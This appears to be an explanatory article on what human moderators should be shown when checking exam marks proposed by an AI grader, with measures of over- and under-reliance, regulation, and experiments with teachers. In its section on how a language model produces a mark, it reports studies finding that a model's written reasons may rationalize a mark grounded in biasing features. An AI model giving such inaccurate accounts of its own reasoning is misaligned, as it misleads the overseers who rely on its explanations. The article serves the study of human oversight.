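# What to show human moderators of AI marking: the mark, the reasons, or the agreement across repeated readings

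## What a moderator does with an AI mark, and what can be shown

In AI marking, software, now usually a large language model, proposes marks for students' work. An exam board or university that uses it will usually ask a person, the moderator, to check each proposed mark and either keep it or change it. Designs differ in what they show the moderator alongside the student's work, and this may affect which marks the moderator changes.

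Take a physics question worth 4 marks. A car starts from rest and accelerates at 2.5 m/s² for 8 seconds; how far does it travel? The mark scheme gives one mark each for the equation, the substitution, the number 80 and the unit, metres. A student writes s = ½at², then ½ × 2.5 × 8², then "80", and stops. The AI grader proposes 3 marks. The moderator's screen could read:

- 3/4
- 3/4, unit missing in the last step
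- 3/4, given by 17 of 20 readings

The mark is the same each time, and it is right. A moderator who sees only "3/4" must either mark the answer again or take the number on trust. With the stated reason, the moderator can check whether the last line has a unit. A reading is one complete run of the AI grader on one piece of work. The count of readings describes how the grader behaved over twenty runs on the same answer, so nothing on the student's page can confirm or refute it.

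Which of these screens leads moderators to change incorrect marks and leave correct ones alone? The answer may well differ between a four-mark calculation and a history essay.

### Moderation and second marking

Exams had checks on marking long before AI. In second marking, another person marks the same work, either "blind" or with the first marker's mark and comments in view. Moderation is usually lighter, with a moderator reviewing existing marks, often only a sample, to see whether the marker has applied the standard correctly, and adjusting them if not. In England, for example, teachers mark some coursework and the exam board then moderates a sample from each school.

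Most exam scripts in England are seen by only one marker, according to Williamson's *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper published by the exams regulator Ofqual in January 2026. Exam boards have limited time and money, so a second marker normally sees a script only if the board selects it for a quality check or investigates it after a query about the result. Senior examiners train markers to apply the mark scheme in the same way, which is called standardisation, and boards may monitor the marks statistically during marking. Having a person review every AI mark would therefore give each script more individual checking than most scripts get now. It would also save little or no labour, and saving labour is the usual reason for wanting AI marking.

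A first marker starts with an answer and a mark scheme and must decide the mark. How much thought this takes depends on the question. Williamson draws on research by Suto and Greatorex, who found that markers match an answer against the expected one, scan the page for a required element, or, in harder cases, evaluate or scrutinise what the student meant. A moderator starts with a mark already given and can finish without doing any of this. Williamson also cites Graydon and Lehman's warning that people may be worse at checking a task than at doing it, particularly when most of what they check is correct and the process lets them skip the thinking that the original task required. Reviewing the output of a fairly good AI grader fits that description closely.

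For the physics answer, the mark scheme determines which marks are wrong. A long essay may have a range of legitimate marks, and exam boards get a single "definitive" one by taking the most senior examiner's mark. Bramley, whom Williamson follows here, prefers to speak of a marker's *agreement* with that examiner in such cases, and to keep *accuracy* for questions with an objectively correct mark. The same caution applies to moderators, because when a moderator moves an essay from 14 to 15, it may be impossible to tell whether they corrected an error or introduced one.

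### How a language model produces a mark

Students in England still write most exam answers by hand, so a program has to transcribe the scanned page before the AI grader can mark it. Williamson points out that language models can "correct" text as they transcribe it. If a model added the missing "m" when transcribing the physics answer, the AI grader would receive an answer worth 4.

From there, the usual steps are these:

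1. The designer assembles a prompt, which contains the question, the mark scheme, the student's answer, instructions about the form of the output and perhaps a few marked examples.
2. The model breaks the text into tokens (words, parts of words, digits) and calculates a probability for every token that could come next.
3. The software picks one token, adds it to the text, and the model calculates again.
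4. When the text reaches the place where the mark belongs, the next token is a digit, and that digit is the mark.

No step in this list adds up marking points unless the designer has built one in. The mark scheme influences the digit only as part of the text that precedes it. Some designers also train the model further on answers that people have already marked, so those markers' good and bad habits affect the output too. Either way, it is hard to establish what a given mark depended on. In Williamson's example, the system might have used only the first half of a long response, and nobody would know without a separate investigation.

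A designer can ask the model for reasons after the mark or before it. If the model has already written "3/4", its explanation continues from that text, and a fluent model will produce a plausible case for 3 whether or not 3 is right. If the reasons come first, they can affect the mark because the model calculates it from text that includes them. For example, "Unit missing in the last step" makes a 3 more likely than a 4.

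Reasons that a model writes before its mark may not be the real reasons for that mark. Williamson cites several studies in which the steps a model wrote out did not match what had determined its answer, and quotes Naismith and colleagues, who warned that GPT-4's rationales for essay ratings could be "rationalizations for decisions actually grounded in biasing features". GPT-4 is now several generations old, but the warning does not depend on the model being weak, because nothing in the way a model generates text guarantees that an explanation describes the calculation behind the mark. A moderator can still use the explanation as a claim about the student's work, since "unit missing" is true or false however the model arrived at the mark.

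**Repeated readings.** Step 3 is the main reason why two readings of the same answer can differ. In most set-ups, the software draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities, rather than always picking the most likely one. Suppose that, where the mark goes, the model gives "3" a probability of 0.85, "4" a probability of 0.12 and "2" a probability of 0.03. Twenty readings will then produce about seventeen 3s, which is how a figure like the one on the moderator's screen arises.

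The figure also depends on a setting called temperature, T, which controls how random the draw is. The software in effect raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At T = 1 the numbers above stay as they are. At T = 0.5 the probability of a "3" becomes

0.85² / (0.85² + 0.12² + 0.03²) ≈ 0.98,

and the same AI grader, with the same answer in front of it, would now agree with itself in nineteen or twenty readings out of twenty. The mark is no more likely to be correct than before. So "17 of 20" means little unless one knows the setting that produced it.

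This arithmetic covers a single token. When the model writes its reasons first, an early difference in wording can lead to a different argument and then a different mark, and the effect of temperature is harder to predict. Tate and colleagues, cited by Williamson, lowered the temperature of an AI grader and found that the marks became more variable for some models and some groups of students, for reasons that are unclear. Some variation remains even at a temperature of zero, where the software should always take the most likely token. Providers also update their models, sometimes without notice, so readings from March and June may come from different systems under the same name.

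Older scoring engines that apply fixed rules, or a fixed formula to measured features of the text, give the same answer the same mark every time. Their agreement across 20 readings would always be 20 of 20, even on answers they mark wrongly. This is a reason not to read agreement as the probability that a mark is right. Experiments are needed to establish how closely agreement and correctness are related for language models.

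The count should also be kept separate from the confidence a model reports about itself. If the screen read "3/4, 85% confident", the 85% might come from the token probabilities or from the model's own written estimate. Williamson considers both unreliable guides to accuracy. A count at least records how many readings gave the same mark.

### Anchoring, over-reliance and under-reliance

Three terms describe what can go wrong once the moderator has seen the mark.

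*Anchoring* is the tendency for a person's judgement to shift towards a number they have already seen. For example, a moderator who would have given an essay 13 out of 20 sees that the AI grader proposed 17, reads the whole essay, and gives it 15. The moderator disagreed with the AI's mark, but seeing it still raised their own by two. Anchoring is not always harmful, since a shift towards a correct mark improves the outcome.

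*Over-reliance* is letting a wrong AI mark stand. Suppose the student did write "80 m", but the transcription missed the faint "m". The AI grader proposes 3, the moderator glances at the tidy calculation and accepts the 3, and the student loses a mark. Lawyers and psychologists often call the tendency behind such decisions automation bias.

*Under-reliance* is overturning a correct AI mark. In the original example, where the answer has no unit, a moderator who distrusts the software or thinks it is too strict about units raises the 3 to a 4. The new mark is wrong because the mark scheme required the unit.

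The last two describe outcomes, and one can count them only where there is a reference mark to compare with. Anchoring describes an influence, and it can be present even when the final decision is right. It can also be present when a moderator changes the AI mark but stays too close to it. A simple tally of changed marks would record the moderator's move from 17 to 15 as independence.

Williamson lists "anchoring effect and/or risk of uncritical human review" as a drawback of having AI mark everything and a person review everything. If a person and the AI instead mark separately, and large discrepancies go to a reviewer, the AI's mark can't anchor the first marker. These are initial observations in a working paper, without experiments behind them, but they show that the regulator's researchers think human review can fail.

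### Why a person is there, and what the rules require

A moderator's obvious purpose is to catch errors, and some of an AI's errors will look unfamiliar. A tired human marker may become harsher or miss a line. Language models have returned a punctuation mark in place of a score, and have given too many marks to nonsense written in impressive vocabulary. The studies Williamson cites for this tested much less capable models than those available at the end of 2026, so these faults may have become rare. The general point is more likely to hold for later models, which is that experience of human markers' mistakes is an imperfect guide to an AI grader's.

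Another purpose of moderation is to make someone responsible for the mark. A student who loses a university place over a mark can reasonably expect somebody to answer for it. Williamson discusses an argument by the legal scholar Tjong Tjin Tai that when a human automatically approves what the software generated, the software is still the decision-maker. By that standard, a moderator who accepts every mark at a glance is not deciding the marks, even if they sign them off.

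In its 2024 policy on AI, Ofqual ruled that using AI as the sole means of deciding a student's mark does not comply with its regulations, because marking decisions require human judgement and AI brings risks of bias, inaccuracy and poor transparency. The January 2026 paper restates this. Schools Week's *Ofqual boss ‘signals anxiety’ to DfE about AI in A-level coursework* reports that the chief regulator, Sir Ian Bauckham, told MPs that AI still makes mistakes and its marks are hard to challenge, but that it can help with quality assurance, for instance by detecting unexpected patterns in examiners' marking.

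The requirement for human judgement would remain even if AI marking became much more accurate. Williamson holds that academic judgement is a deliberative act and that no current AI system performs it. One can dispute this view, but more accurate marks would not settle the dispute, because it is about what judgement is.

There is a wrinkle for anyone planning a moderation step. In most places Williamson refers to AI as the *sole* marker, but in one passage describes use as a "sole or primary marker" as non-compliant. In all three versions of the physics screen the AI grader marks first and a person reviews, which makes it at least arguable that the AI is the primary marker. Williamson also calls the type and degree of human involvement that would suffice for accountability an open regulatory question. An exam board could not safely assume that adding a moderator is enough. (The rule applies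 to qualifications that Ofqual regulates, such as GCSEs and A levels, and not to a university's marking of its own degrees.)

The EU AI Act allows "high-risk" uses of AI but subjects them to extra duties. The high-risk class includes systems "intended to be used to evaluate learning outcomes" (quoted by Limante, 2026, in *AI in Education*). Such systems are included because, according to the European Commission's *Recital 56* page, they may determine the course of a person's education and career, and so that person's ability to earn a living.

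A system that only proposes a mark can still qualify. The European Commission's *Education and vocational training* page includes among its examples systems that analyse tests and exams counting towards a final evaluation and propose grades for them. A tool that looks for anomalies in grading that instructors have already done can be exempt. An AI grader that re-marks each script and flags disagreements with the human marker lies somewhere between these examples, and the page does not discuss it.

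Having a moderator also does not take the system out of the high-risk class. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, state explicitly that a provider cannot obtain an exemption simply by adding a requirement for human involvement. Human oversight is one of the duties that apply to high-risk systems.

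The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed those duties to 2 December 2027 for this group of systems. Systems already on the market by then come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, whose providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A state examination body would presumably fall under that exception.

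Article 14 covers oversight. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, a provider must supply the system in such a way that the people overseeing it can, as appropriate and proportionate:

- understand its capacities and limitations
- remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output
- interpret that output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse it
- stop the system

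The duty to have two people verify a result separately concerns remote biometric identification, and has no counterpart for marking.

A rule can require a human reviewer without specifying what the reviewer should see. Article 14 of the AI Act comes closest to specifying this where it mentions "appropriate human-machine interface tools" and correct interpretation of the system's output, but it does not require providers to show reasons or agreement across readings, or to withhold the mark until the moderator has formed a view. A provider could show a moderator any of the three physics screens, add a button for changing the mark and a warning about over-reliance, and have a fair argument that it had met these particular points, even if the screen itself encouraged over-reliance. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, criticises the Act for focusing on providers without adequately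 addressing design and context as causes of over-reliance.

In practice, whoever builds or buys the system decides what the moderator sees. They have little direct evidence for that decision, because few experiments have tested people who actually grade. One of these experiments was with teachers in Greece.

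## How to measure whether moderators decide better

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,339 teachers in Greece each saw one piece of student work with a proposed mark of 5 out of 10, attributed to either an AI system or a colleague, and then gave the mark they thought the work deserved. The proposed mark was always wrong, because the work deserved an 8 or a 2. The experiment could therefore measure how well teachers correct wrong marks, but not how often they change correct ones. Most of the marks a moderator sees from a reasonably accurate AI grader are correct, so a test of a moderation screen has to include both correct and wrong marks.

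### The four outcomes of a review

An AI mark is right or wrong, and the moderator keeps it or changes it:

| | Moderator changes the mark | Moderator keeps the mark |
|---|---|---|
| AI mark is wrong | error caught | error missed (over-reliance) |
| AI mark is right | good mark spoiled (under-reliance) | good mark kept |

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, build their analysis of human review on the same four cases. Three measures follow from them:

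- **Catch rate:** wrong AI marks that moderators change, divided by all wrong AI marks.
- **False overturn rate:** right AI marks that moderators change, divided by all right AI marks.
- **Likelihood ratio of an overturn:** the catch rate divided by the false overturn rate.

The catch rate and the false overturn rate are not much use separately, because a moderator can get a catch rate of 100% by changing every mark or a false overturn rate of zero by changing none. Dividing the catch rate by the false overturn rate gives the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as likely moderators are to change a wrong mark as a right one. At a ratio of 1, they are equally likely to change either, so their changes give no information about where the errors are.

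Suppose an AI grader marks 1,000 scripts and gets 100 of them wrong. An exam board tries two displays (the numbers are invented):

| | No review | Display A | Display B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | – | 50% | 70% |
| False overturn rate | – | 2% | 8% |
| Wrong AI marks left standing | 100 | 50 | 30 |
| Right AI marks spoiled | 0 | 18 | 72 |
| Wrong marks at the end | 100 | 68 | 102 |

Moderators using Display B catch 20 more of the 100 wrong marks than those using Display A, but they also change 8% of the 900 right marks to wrong ones. Those 72 new errors leave the students with slightly worse marks overall than if nobody had reviewed them, so anyone who chose Display B by looking only at errors caught would miss the harm it does.

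The table assumes that every wrong mark a moderator changes becomes right. This is always true for the yes-or-no decisions that Schoeffer and colleagues analyse, but not for marks. On a 4-mark question, a moderator might see that a 2 is too low and raise it to 4 when the answer deserved 3. If moderators using Display A corrected only 80% of the 50 wrong marks they changed, 10 would still be wrong, and the total number of wrong marks would be 78 instead of 68.

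### When review improves accuracy at all

Let e be the AI grader's error rate, c the catch rate and f the false overturn rate. Before review, the share of wrong marks is e. Afterwards it is

e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × f,

which is the errors missed plus the errors introduced. Review helps only if this is smaller than e, and that simplifies to

**c × e > f × (1 − e).**

For Display A the two sides are 5% and 1.8%. For Display B they are 7% and 7.2%, so it narrowly fails. Dividing both sides by f × e gives the same rule in terms of the likelihood ratio, which has to exceed (1 − e)/e. The bar rises quickly as the AI grader improves:

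| AI error rate | Highest false overturn rate at which review breaks even, if the catch rate is 50% | Likelihood ratio needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12.5% | 4 |
| 10% | 5.6% | 9 |
| 5% | 2.6% | 19 |
| 2% | 1.0% | 49 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 99 |

At an error rate of 2%, 1,000 scripts contain 20 wrong marks. If moderators correct half of them, they must wrongly change fewer than 10 of the 980 right marks for review to improve accuracy. With Display A's false overturn rate of 2%, they would now change about 20 right marks to fix 10 wrong ones. The display and the moderators' rates haven't changed, but review has become harmful because the AI grader improved. Accuracy alone therefore becomes a weaker argument for human review as AI graders improve. Another argument is that Ofqual (2026) rules out AI as the sole marker at any error rate.

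Schoeffer and colleagues also derive a limit on how many marks moderators can change before they must be lowering accuracy. The limit is 2e of all marks, because at most e of the changes can be corrections, and any changes beyond that are to marks that were already right. If the AI's error rate is 2%, for example, a moderation team that changes 5% of marks is lowering accuracy. A board can tell this from the number of changes and a good estimate of e, without knowing which changes were mistaken. Moderators who stay under the limit can still lower accuracy, as Display B's do when they change 14.2% of marks, well under the 20% limit for their AI grader.

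In *Smarter Together* (Uma, Ghosh and Mustaqim, 2026), 14 primary-school teachers in Singapore reviewed AI marks in maths, with the AI's reasons set out either step by step or as a summary. Teachers were 11.5 times as likely to overturn a wrong mark as a correct one when they saw the steps, and 4.6 times as likely when they saw the summary. By the break-even rule, these likelihood ratios mean that review with the steps improves accuracy if the AI grader is wrong on more than 8% of answers, and review with the summary does so if it is wrong on more than about 18%.

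In the main part of that experiment, a quarter of the AI marks were wrong, so both displays passed comfortably. But when the same researchers tested their AI grader on 2,000 answers, it was wrong on only 1.6% of 1-mark questions, 7.0% of 2-mark, 13.6% of 3-mark and 16.0% of 4-mark questions. If the teachers' likelihood ratios carried over, review with the steps would improve the marks on 3- and 4-mark questions but make them worse on 1- and 2-mark questions, and review with the summary would make them worse on all four types.

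That assumption is doubtful. The ratios come from few teachers, and only from answers where the teacher chose to look at the AI's mark. Teachers might also change fewer marks, right or wrong, once they learned that errors were rare. Schoeffer and colleagues cite work by Dunning and colleagues in which people tended to over-rely on highly capable AI and under-rely on weaker AI. So c and f are unlikely to stay fixed when e changes, and a board should measure them at close to the error rate it expects in use.

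Time gives a separate break-even point. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models a person checking an AI's draft for a single possible error. Checking is worth the time only if the AI's error rate exceeds

(average time to find an error) / (cost of an error nobody finds − time to repair one).

If an error takes 5 minutes to find, 10 to repair and 600 to deal with if missed, the threshold is 5/590, or about 0.85%. This model assumes that a checker never damages a sound draft, so it leaves out false overturns. A moderation scheme has to pass both tests, and it can fail on accuracy even if moderation takes no time.

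Lijo also tested how a false belief about the error rate affects checking, using an AI reviewer rather than people. When the prompt understated the drafter's error rate tenfold, the reviewer checked 7 fewer of the 9 figures in each brief, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. If moderators respond at all similarly, what a board tells them about the AI grader's accuracy will also affect the catch rate, so two displays are comparable only if both groups are told the same thing.

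### Marks on a scale

Counting right and wrong marks suits a 4-mark calculation. On an essay out of 20, it treats a mark that is one too high the same as a mark that is six too high. *Mean absolute error* avoids this by averaging the distance between the final mark and the reference mark, ignoring whether the final mark is too high or too low. Take three invented essays:

| | Reference mark | AI mark | Final mark |
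|---|---|---|---|
| Essay 1 | 14 | 17 | 15 |
| Essay 2 | 12 | 12 | 13 |
| Essay 3 | 16 | 15 | 15 |

The AI grader's mean absolute error is (3 + 0 + 1)/3 = 1.33 marks. After review it is (1 + 1 + 1)/3 = 1. The moderator improved the marks by this measure, although the AI grader got one essay exactly right and the moderator got none. The right measure depends on what the marks are for. If a grade boundary lies at 13, the change to Essay 2 may matter more than the other two essays together.

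Goulas and colleagues used the same distance as their outcome, with one piece of work per teacher. A teacher who left the 5 alone when the fair mark was 8 had an error of 3. When the 5 was too low and carried the AI label, the average error was about 1.6. That average could mean that all the teachers moved roughly halfway, or that about half left the 5 alone while the others gave the full 8. The two patterns would need different remedies, so the spread of final marks is worth publishing too. The average *signed* error, which keeps the plus and minus signs, is also useful because it shows whether review makes marking more generous or more severe overall.

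Anyone who still wants to count errors on a longer question has to decide how far off a mark must be to count as wrong, and that choice can change the conclusion. On 4-mark questions, the AI grader that Uma and colleagues tested matched the reference mark exactly on 84.0% of answers and came within one mark on 99.2%. Its error rate is therefore 16% if any difference counts as an error, or 0.8% if only differences of more than one mark count. The likelihood ratio that would justify review is about 5 under the first definition and 124 under the second.

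None of these measures shows how far the AI mark *influenced* the moderator. The usual measure of that is *weight of advice*:

(final mark − initial mark) / (AI mark − initial mark).

The anchored moderator from earlier, who went from 13 to 15 after seeing a 17, has a weight of advice of (15 − 13)/(17 − 13) = 0.5. A weight of 0 means the AI mark had no effect, and 1 means the moderator adopted it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which people moved about 30% of the way towards advice on average.

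The moderator has to record the initial mark before seeing the AI's. Suppose the same moderator records it only after seeing the 17, having by then moved from 13 to 15. If the final mark is also 15, the formula gives zero even though the AI influenced the moderator. The final mark alone can't reveal that influence either because, as *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) points out, a person can end up close to a model's answer for different reasons. Two moderators may both give 16 when the AI grader proposed 17, one having started at 12 (a weight of 0.8) and the other at 16 (a weight of zero).

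Rosbach and colleagues had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first without AI and then two weeks later with an AI's estimate in view. The gap makes it less likely that people repeat the answer they remember. However, experts also disagree with themselves after two weeks, so part of any change in their estimates may be ordinary inconsistency. A group that judges the work twice *without* AI would show how large that part is.

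The formula also divides by zero when the initial mark equals the AI mark, and that script drops out of the analysis. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) warns that when the two marks are close, small changes produce large values. With an initial mark of 16 and an AI mark of 17, final marks of 15 and 18 give weights of −1 and 2. Researchers often clip such values to the range from 0 to 1, but Rosbach and colleagues note that this can distort the average and mask the true size of the effect. An alternative formula that always stays between 0 and 1 loses the direction of the change. A moderator who starts at 13, sees 17 and drops to 11 has a weight of advice of −0.5, but the alternative gives 0.25, as if the moderator had moved a little towards the AI mark.

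Weight of advice does not measure accuracy either, because the ideal weight depends on the reference mark. In the example, the ideal weight is 1 if the reference mark is 17 and 0 if it is 13.

### Acceptance, agreement and trust

Software can record how often moderators accept the AI's mark without anyone setting a reference mark, but Schoeffer and colleagues show that the same acceptance rate can go with very different accuracy. Suppose an AI gets seven of ten decisions right, and a person accepts seven and overrides three. All ten final decisions are right if the person overrides the three wrong ones, but only four are right if the person overrides three of the right ones. The acceptance rate is 70% either way, while final accuracy can range from 40% to 100%.

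Final accuracy can also mislead if it is reported without the rates behind it. Suppose the moderators using Display B accepted every AI mark. The number of wrong marks would fall from 102 to 100, and the board could announce that accuracy had improved even though the catch rate was zero. Schoeffer and colleagues point out more generally that two changes to a display can raise accuracy equally, one by making people override more and the other by making them override less.

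It also helps to know why a display falls short. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) divides the loss into two parts. One comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and the other from failing to tell good recommendations from bad ones. If Display B's moderators are too quick to change marks, telling them to leave doubtful cases alone might be enough. If they can't tell which marks are wrong, that instruction will reduce the catch rate along with the false overturn rate, and they need better information.

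Agreement between the moderator's final mark and the AI's has a different weakness. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that it does not separate people who rely on the AI from people whose own judgement happens to match it. A moderator who marks the physics answer from scratch and gets 3 agrees with the AI grader exactly as much as one who accepts its 3 without looking at the answer. Recording the moderator's own mark before they see the AI's does not resolve such cases, because reliance cannot be inferred when the two already match, according to *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025).

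Some researchers therefore count only the cases where the two differ. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies, ten of which measured relative AI reliance. This is how often people who were wrong at first switch to correct AI advice. Relative self-reliance is how often people who were right at first reject wrong advice. These are good measures of how advice affects a person's judgement, but they are less suited to judging a moderation screen, because they need a first decision, and moderators who see the AI mark from the start never make one. Twenty of the 22 studies asked people to decide before and after seeing the advice, and twenty tested novices rather than people with relevant expertise, so their results may not apply to an examiner who opens a script with "3/4" already beside it.

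Reported trust is an even less direct measure of accuracy. The teachers in the study by Uma and colleagues rated the summaries slightly higher for trust and ease of understanding, yet they accepted the AI's mark more often with the step-by-step reasons (84% against 73% when the system labelled its confidence high, and 48% against 38% when the label was low). A board that chose a display from these ratings would have picked the summary, even though the overturns teachers made with it were a poorer guide to errors. Surveys can still show whether moderators find a screen tiring or confusing.

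### What counts as the right mark

Every accuracy measure above needs a reference mark. Exam boards in England already use such marks, known as "definitive" marks, to monitor examiners. *Marking consistencies*, an Ofqual report, explains that the principal examiner, sometimes with a small group of senior examiners, marks selected answers in advance. The board mixes these answers, called seeds, into examiners' allocations. According to Ofqual's *Marking consistency metrics* (2016), seeds typically make up about 5% of the work, and examiners mark them without seeing the definitive mark. A board could use the same answers to test moderators of AI marks.

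In subjects where marking requires judgement, competent examiners often disagree with the definitive mark, which a senior examiner sets. Dickens, in *Half of English literature exam papers not given correct grade*, reported Ofqual's finding that nearly half of pupils did not receive the definitive grade on one English literature paper, because of inconsistent marking and the design of the tests. If moderators review AI marks on such a paper, many of their "false overturns" may be defensible disagreements with the senior examiner.

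Mistakes in the reference marks distort the results most when the AI grader is good. If the AI grader is wrong on 20 of 1,000 short answers and the reference mark is wrong on 30 others, the scoring will show 50 AI errors, 30 of which are not errors at all. A perfect moderator, who changes only the 20 real errors, gets a catch rate of 40%, and one who shares the senior examiner's misconceptions would score better.

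The choice of reference marks matters in mathematics too. Uma and colleagues had teachers mark each answer twice, without seeing each other's marks, and a senior teacher with 15 years' experience verified every mark. Against this reference, the AI grader was exactly right on 84.0% of the 4-mark questions and the human markers on 72.2%, so a reference set by ordinary markers could have given quite different results. The researchers also traced 26% of the AI grader's errors to gaps in the marking guidelines. The same problem had arisen in a pilot, where "9:00 AM" was correct and "09:00 AM" was wrong, but the guidelines did not list every permitted format. Whether such an answer earns its mark is a matter of convention, and moderators can hardly be expected to apply a convention they have never seen.

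For essays, it seems better to have several senior examiners mark each script independently, without seeing the AI's mark, and to keep all their marks. If they give 13, 14 and 16, an AI mark of 15 is within the range that experts consider reasonable. Changing it to 14 is therefore neither a catch nor a false overturn, although it would have counted as a catch if the principal examiner's 14 were the only reference mark. An AI mark of 19 is outside the range, and lowering it to 16 is a clear improvement. The board can then calculate the catch rate and false overturn rate from the clear cases, and use mean absolute error from the average senior mark for the rest. This method takes more of the senior examiners' time. It also leaves some discretion, because one eccentric examiner can widen the range until almost no mark counts as wrong, so the board should fix the rule before it sees any moderator's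 decisions.

Goulas and colleagues left little room for argument about the fair mark by constructing the student work themselves. Each exercise had five elements, and a list beside it labelled each one correct or incorrect, so four correct elements meant 8 out of 10 and one meant 2. But the list also removed the hardest part of a moderator's job, because the teachers did not have to find the mistakes in the work before deciding what to do about the mark of 5.

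## Showing the mark alone

A moderator who sees only "3/4" beside the physics answer has almost nothing to read, so the display is quick and inexpensive to use. It also contains no fluent explanation that might persuade the moderator to accept a wrong mark. To find out whether the 3 is right, the moderator has to go back to the student's work, which is the purpose of the check.

However, the moderator still sees a number, so anchoring remains possible, and nothing on the screen shows where to look. Suppose the AI grader gives an answer 3/4 and the moderator thinks it deserves 4. Either the AI grader has made a mistake or the moderator has overlooked a missing unit, and the mark alone does not help the moderator tell which.

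The two advantages also conflict. Rereading the work properly takes about as long as marking it, so a moderator who saves much time is probably not rereading it properly.

### The AI label in the Greek experiment

The teachers in Greece saw a bare mark, with no reasons for the 5 out of 10, which was 3 marks too low or too high. The average errors after their decisions were:

| | Colleague's label | AI label | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
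|---|---|---|---|
| 5 is too low (fair mark 8; 677 teachers) | 1.384 | 1.584 | +0.300 (0.104 to 0.496) |
| 5 is too high (fair mark 2; 662 teachers) | 1.930 | 1.813 | −0.108 (−0.627 to 0.412) |

These figures come from the article's table; the text gives slightly different ones (1.386 and 1.586 for the harsh mark, 1.942 and 1.818 for the lenient one), but the conclusions are the same. When the mark was too harsh, teachers corrected less of the error if they believed an AI had given the mark. When it was too lenient, this belief made no statistically significant difference.

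Goulas and colleagues summarise the first result as a 22% larger error, which is the adjusted difference of 0.3 divided by the average error under the colleague's label. The adjustment accounts for teacher characteristics including subject, county, age and experience. Without it, the averages differ by 0.2, or 14%. Both percentages compare the average size of the error, not the share of teachers who corrected the mark. If every teacher had either left the 5 alone or given the full 8, a difference of 0.3 would mean that one more teacher in ten left it alone.

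The finding of no difference for the lenient mark is uncertain, because its confidence interval includes an effect as large as the one for the harsh mark. The article reports a significant difference between the effects of the harsh and lenient marks when a single model covers both, but their separate confidence intervals overlap.

If most teachers chose a mark between the 5 and the fair mark, the AI label went with slightly lower final marks in both rows of the table. Lower marks are further from an 8 and closer to a 2. The teachers may have deferred to the AI only when it was harsh, as the article argues, or the AI label may have made them a little stricter whatever mark the AI proposed. The lenient estimate is too imprecise to show which explanation is right.

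Averaged over both directions, the error was almost the same under the two labels, at about 1.66 for the colleague's and 1.70 for the AI's. The finding therefore depends on separating harsh marks from lenient ones. The experiment's public registration, *Understanding teacher perceptions of AI grading recommendations* (Goulas and Megalokonomou, 2024), planned for 600 participants and a comparison of the two labels. It mentioned different scenarios but not the direction of the error. The registered outcome was how close teachers came to the first grader's mark, while the published one is how far they ended up from the fair mark. That change matters little, because the distances from those two marks add up to 3 for any final mark between them.

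#### How much error remained under either label

Labelling the mark as a colleague's or an AI's made a modest difference, but the error was large under both labels. Teachers had a list showing that four of the five elements were correct, yet their marks were still off by an average of 46% of the original error when the 5 came from a colleague and 53% when it came from an AI. For the lenient mark, the figures were 64% for a colleague and 60% for an AI. Teachers may have corrected lenient marks equally well under both labels, but on average most of the error remained.

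Anchoring on the 5 may explain some of the remaining error, but nobody can say how much, because every teacher saw a 5 and no group marked the same work without a suggestion. Some teachers might have given 7 rather than 8 anyway because they thought the incorrect element was the important one, or 4 rather than 2 because they dislike giving very low marks. The experiment measures the effect of adding an AI label to a visible mark, but not the effect of showing the mark.

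#### Why the label mattered

After choosing a mark, teachers rated the original grader from −5 to +5 on ability, responsibility, fairness, intent and how well they understood its reasoning. For the harsh mark, Goulas and colleagues attribute about 73% of the label's effect to perceived ability and 47% to perceived responsibility. The shares add up to more than 100% because the ratings overlap. In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, an August 2026 article about the study, Megalokonomou explains, "When it's being strict, people read that as competence."

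However, the article's statements about ability are hard to reconcile. In one place, it reports that when the mark was harsh, teachers rated the grader as more able if it was labelled as AI than if it was labelled as a colleague. In another, it reports that teachers rated the human grader as more able in both scenarios, but by a smaller margin when the mark was harsh.

The difference matters because this kind of analysis multiplies the label's effect on the rating by the rating's effect on the remaining error. For the harsh mark, the product is positive (0.218). If teachers rated the AI as less able, the first effect is negative, so the second must be negative too. Teachers who thought more highly of the grader would then have left less of its error in place, which is the opposite of the explanation offered. The main text does not resolve this, and the ratings for each group are in the supplement.

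The timing adds to the doubt, because a teacher who has just left a 5 unchanged has a reason to say that the grader was capable. Goulas and colleagues call this part of the evidence suggestive. The finding that the label changed marks does not depend on this evidence, since labels were assigned to teachers at random.

They also found the label's effect on the harsh mark mainly among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees, taught humanities or were confident with technology. In each of these groups, the effect was between 0.44 and 0.53 of a mark. Some of the confidence intervals, including those for age, overlap with those of the opposite groups, and they advise caution. A board would be unwise to pick its moderators by age on this evidence.

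#### What one decision per teacher leaves out

Each teacher made one decision about a fictional student, in a survey that typically took about seven minutes. A real moderator sees hundreds of marks from the same AI grader and can learn where it goes wrong, or get used to clicking "accept". Because of the checklist, the experiment tested willingness to overrule the AI more than ability to find its mistakes. Goulas and colleagues note that ambiguity, time pressure and fatigue in real marking could lead people to rely on the AI more or to judge more independently.

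*How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2025) is a registered plan for a trial in which about 1,500 teachers would grade several short pieces of work with no AI suggestion, with a suggested grade alone, or with the same grade plus some context and a one-sentence rationale. Some of the suggested grades would be wrong, so the trial could measure how often teachers catch wrong grades and how often they overturn right ones, and compare these rates with and without a visible reason. The registry entry gives no results.

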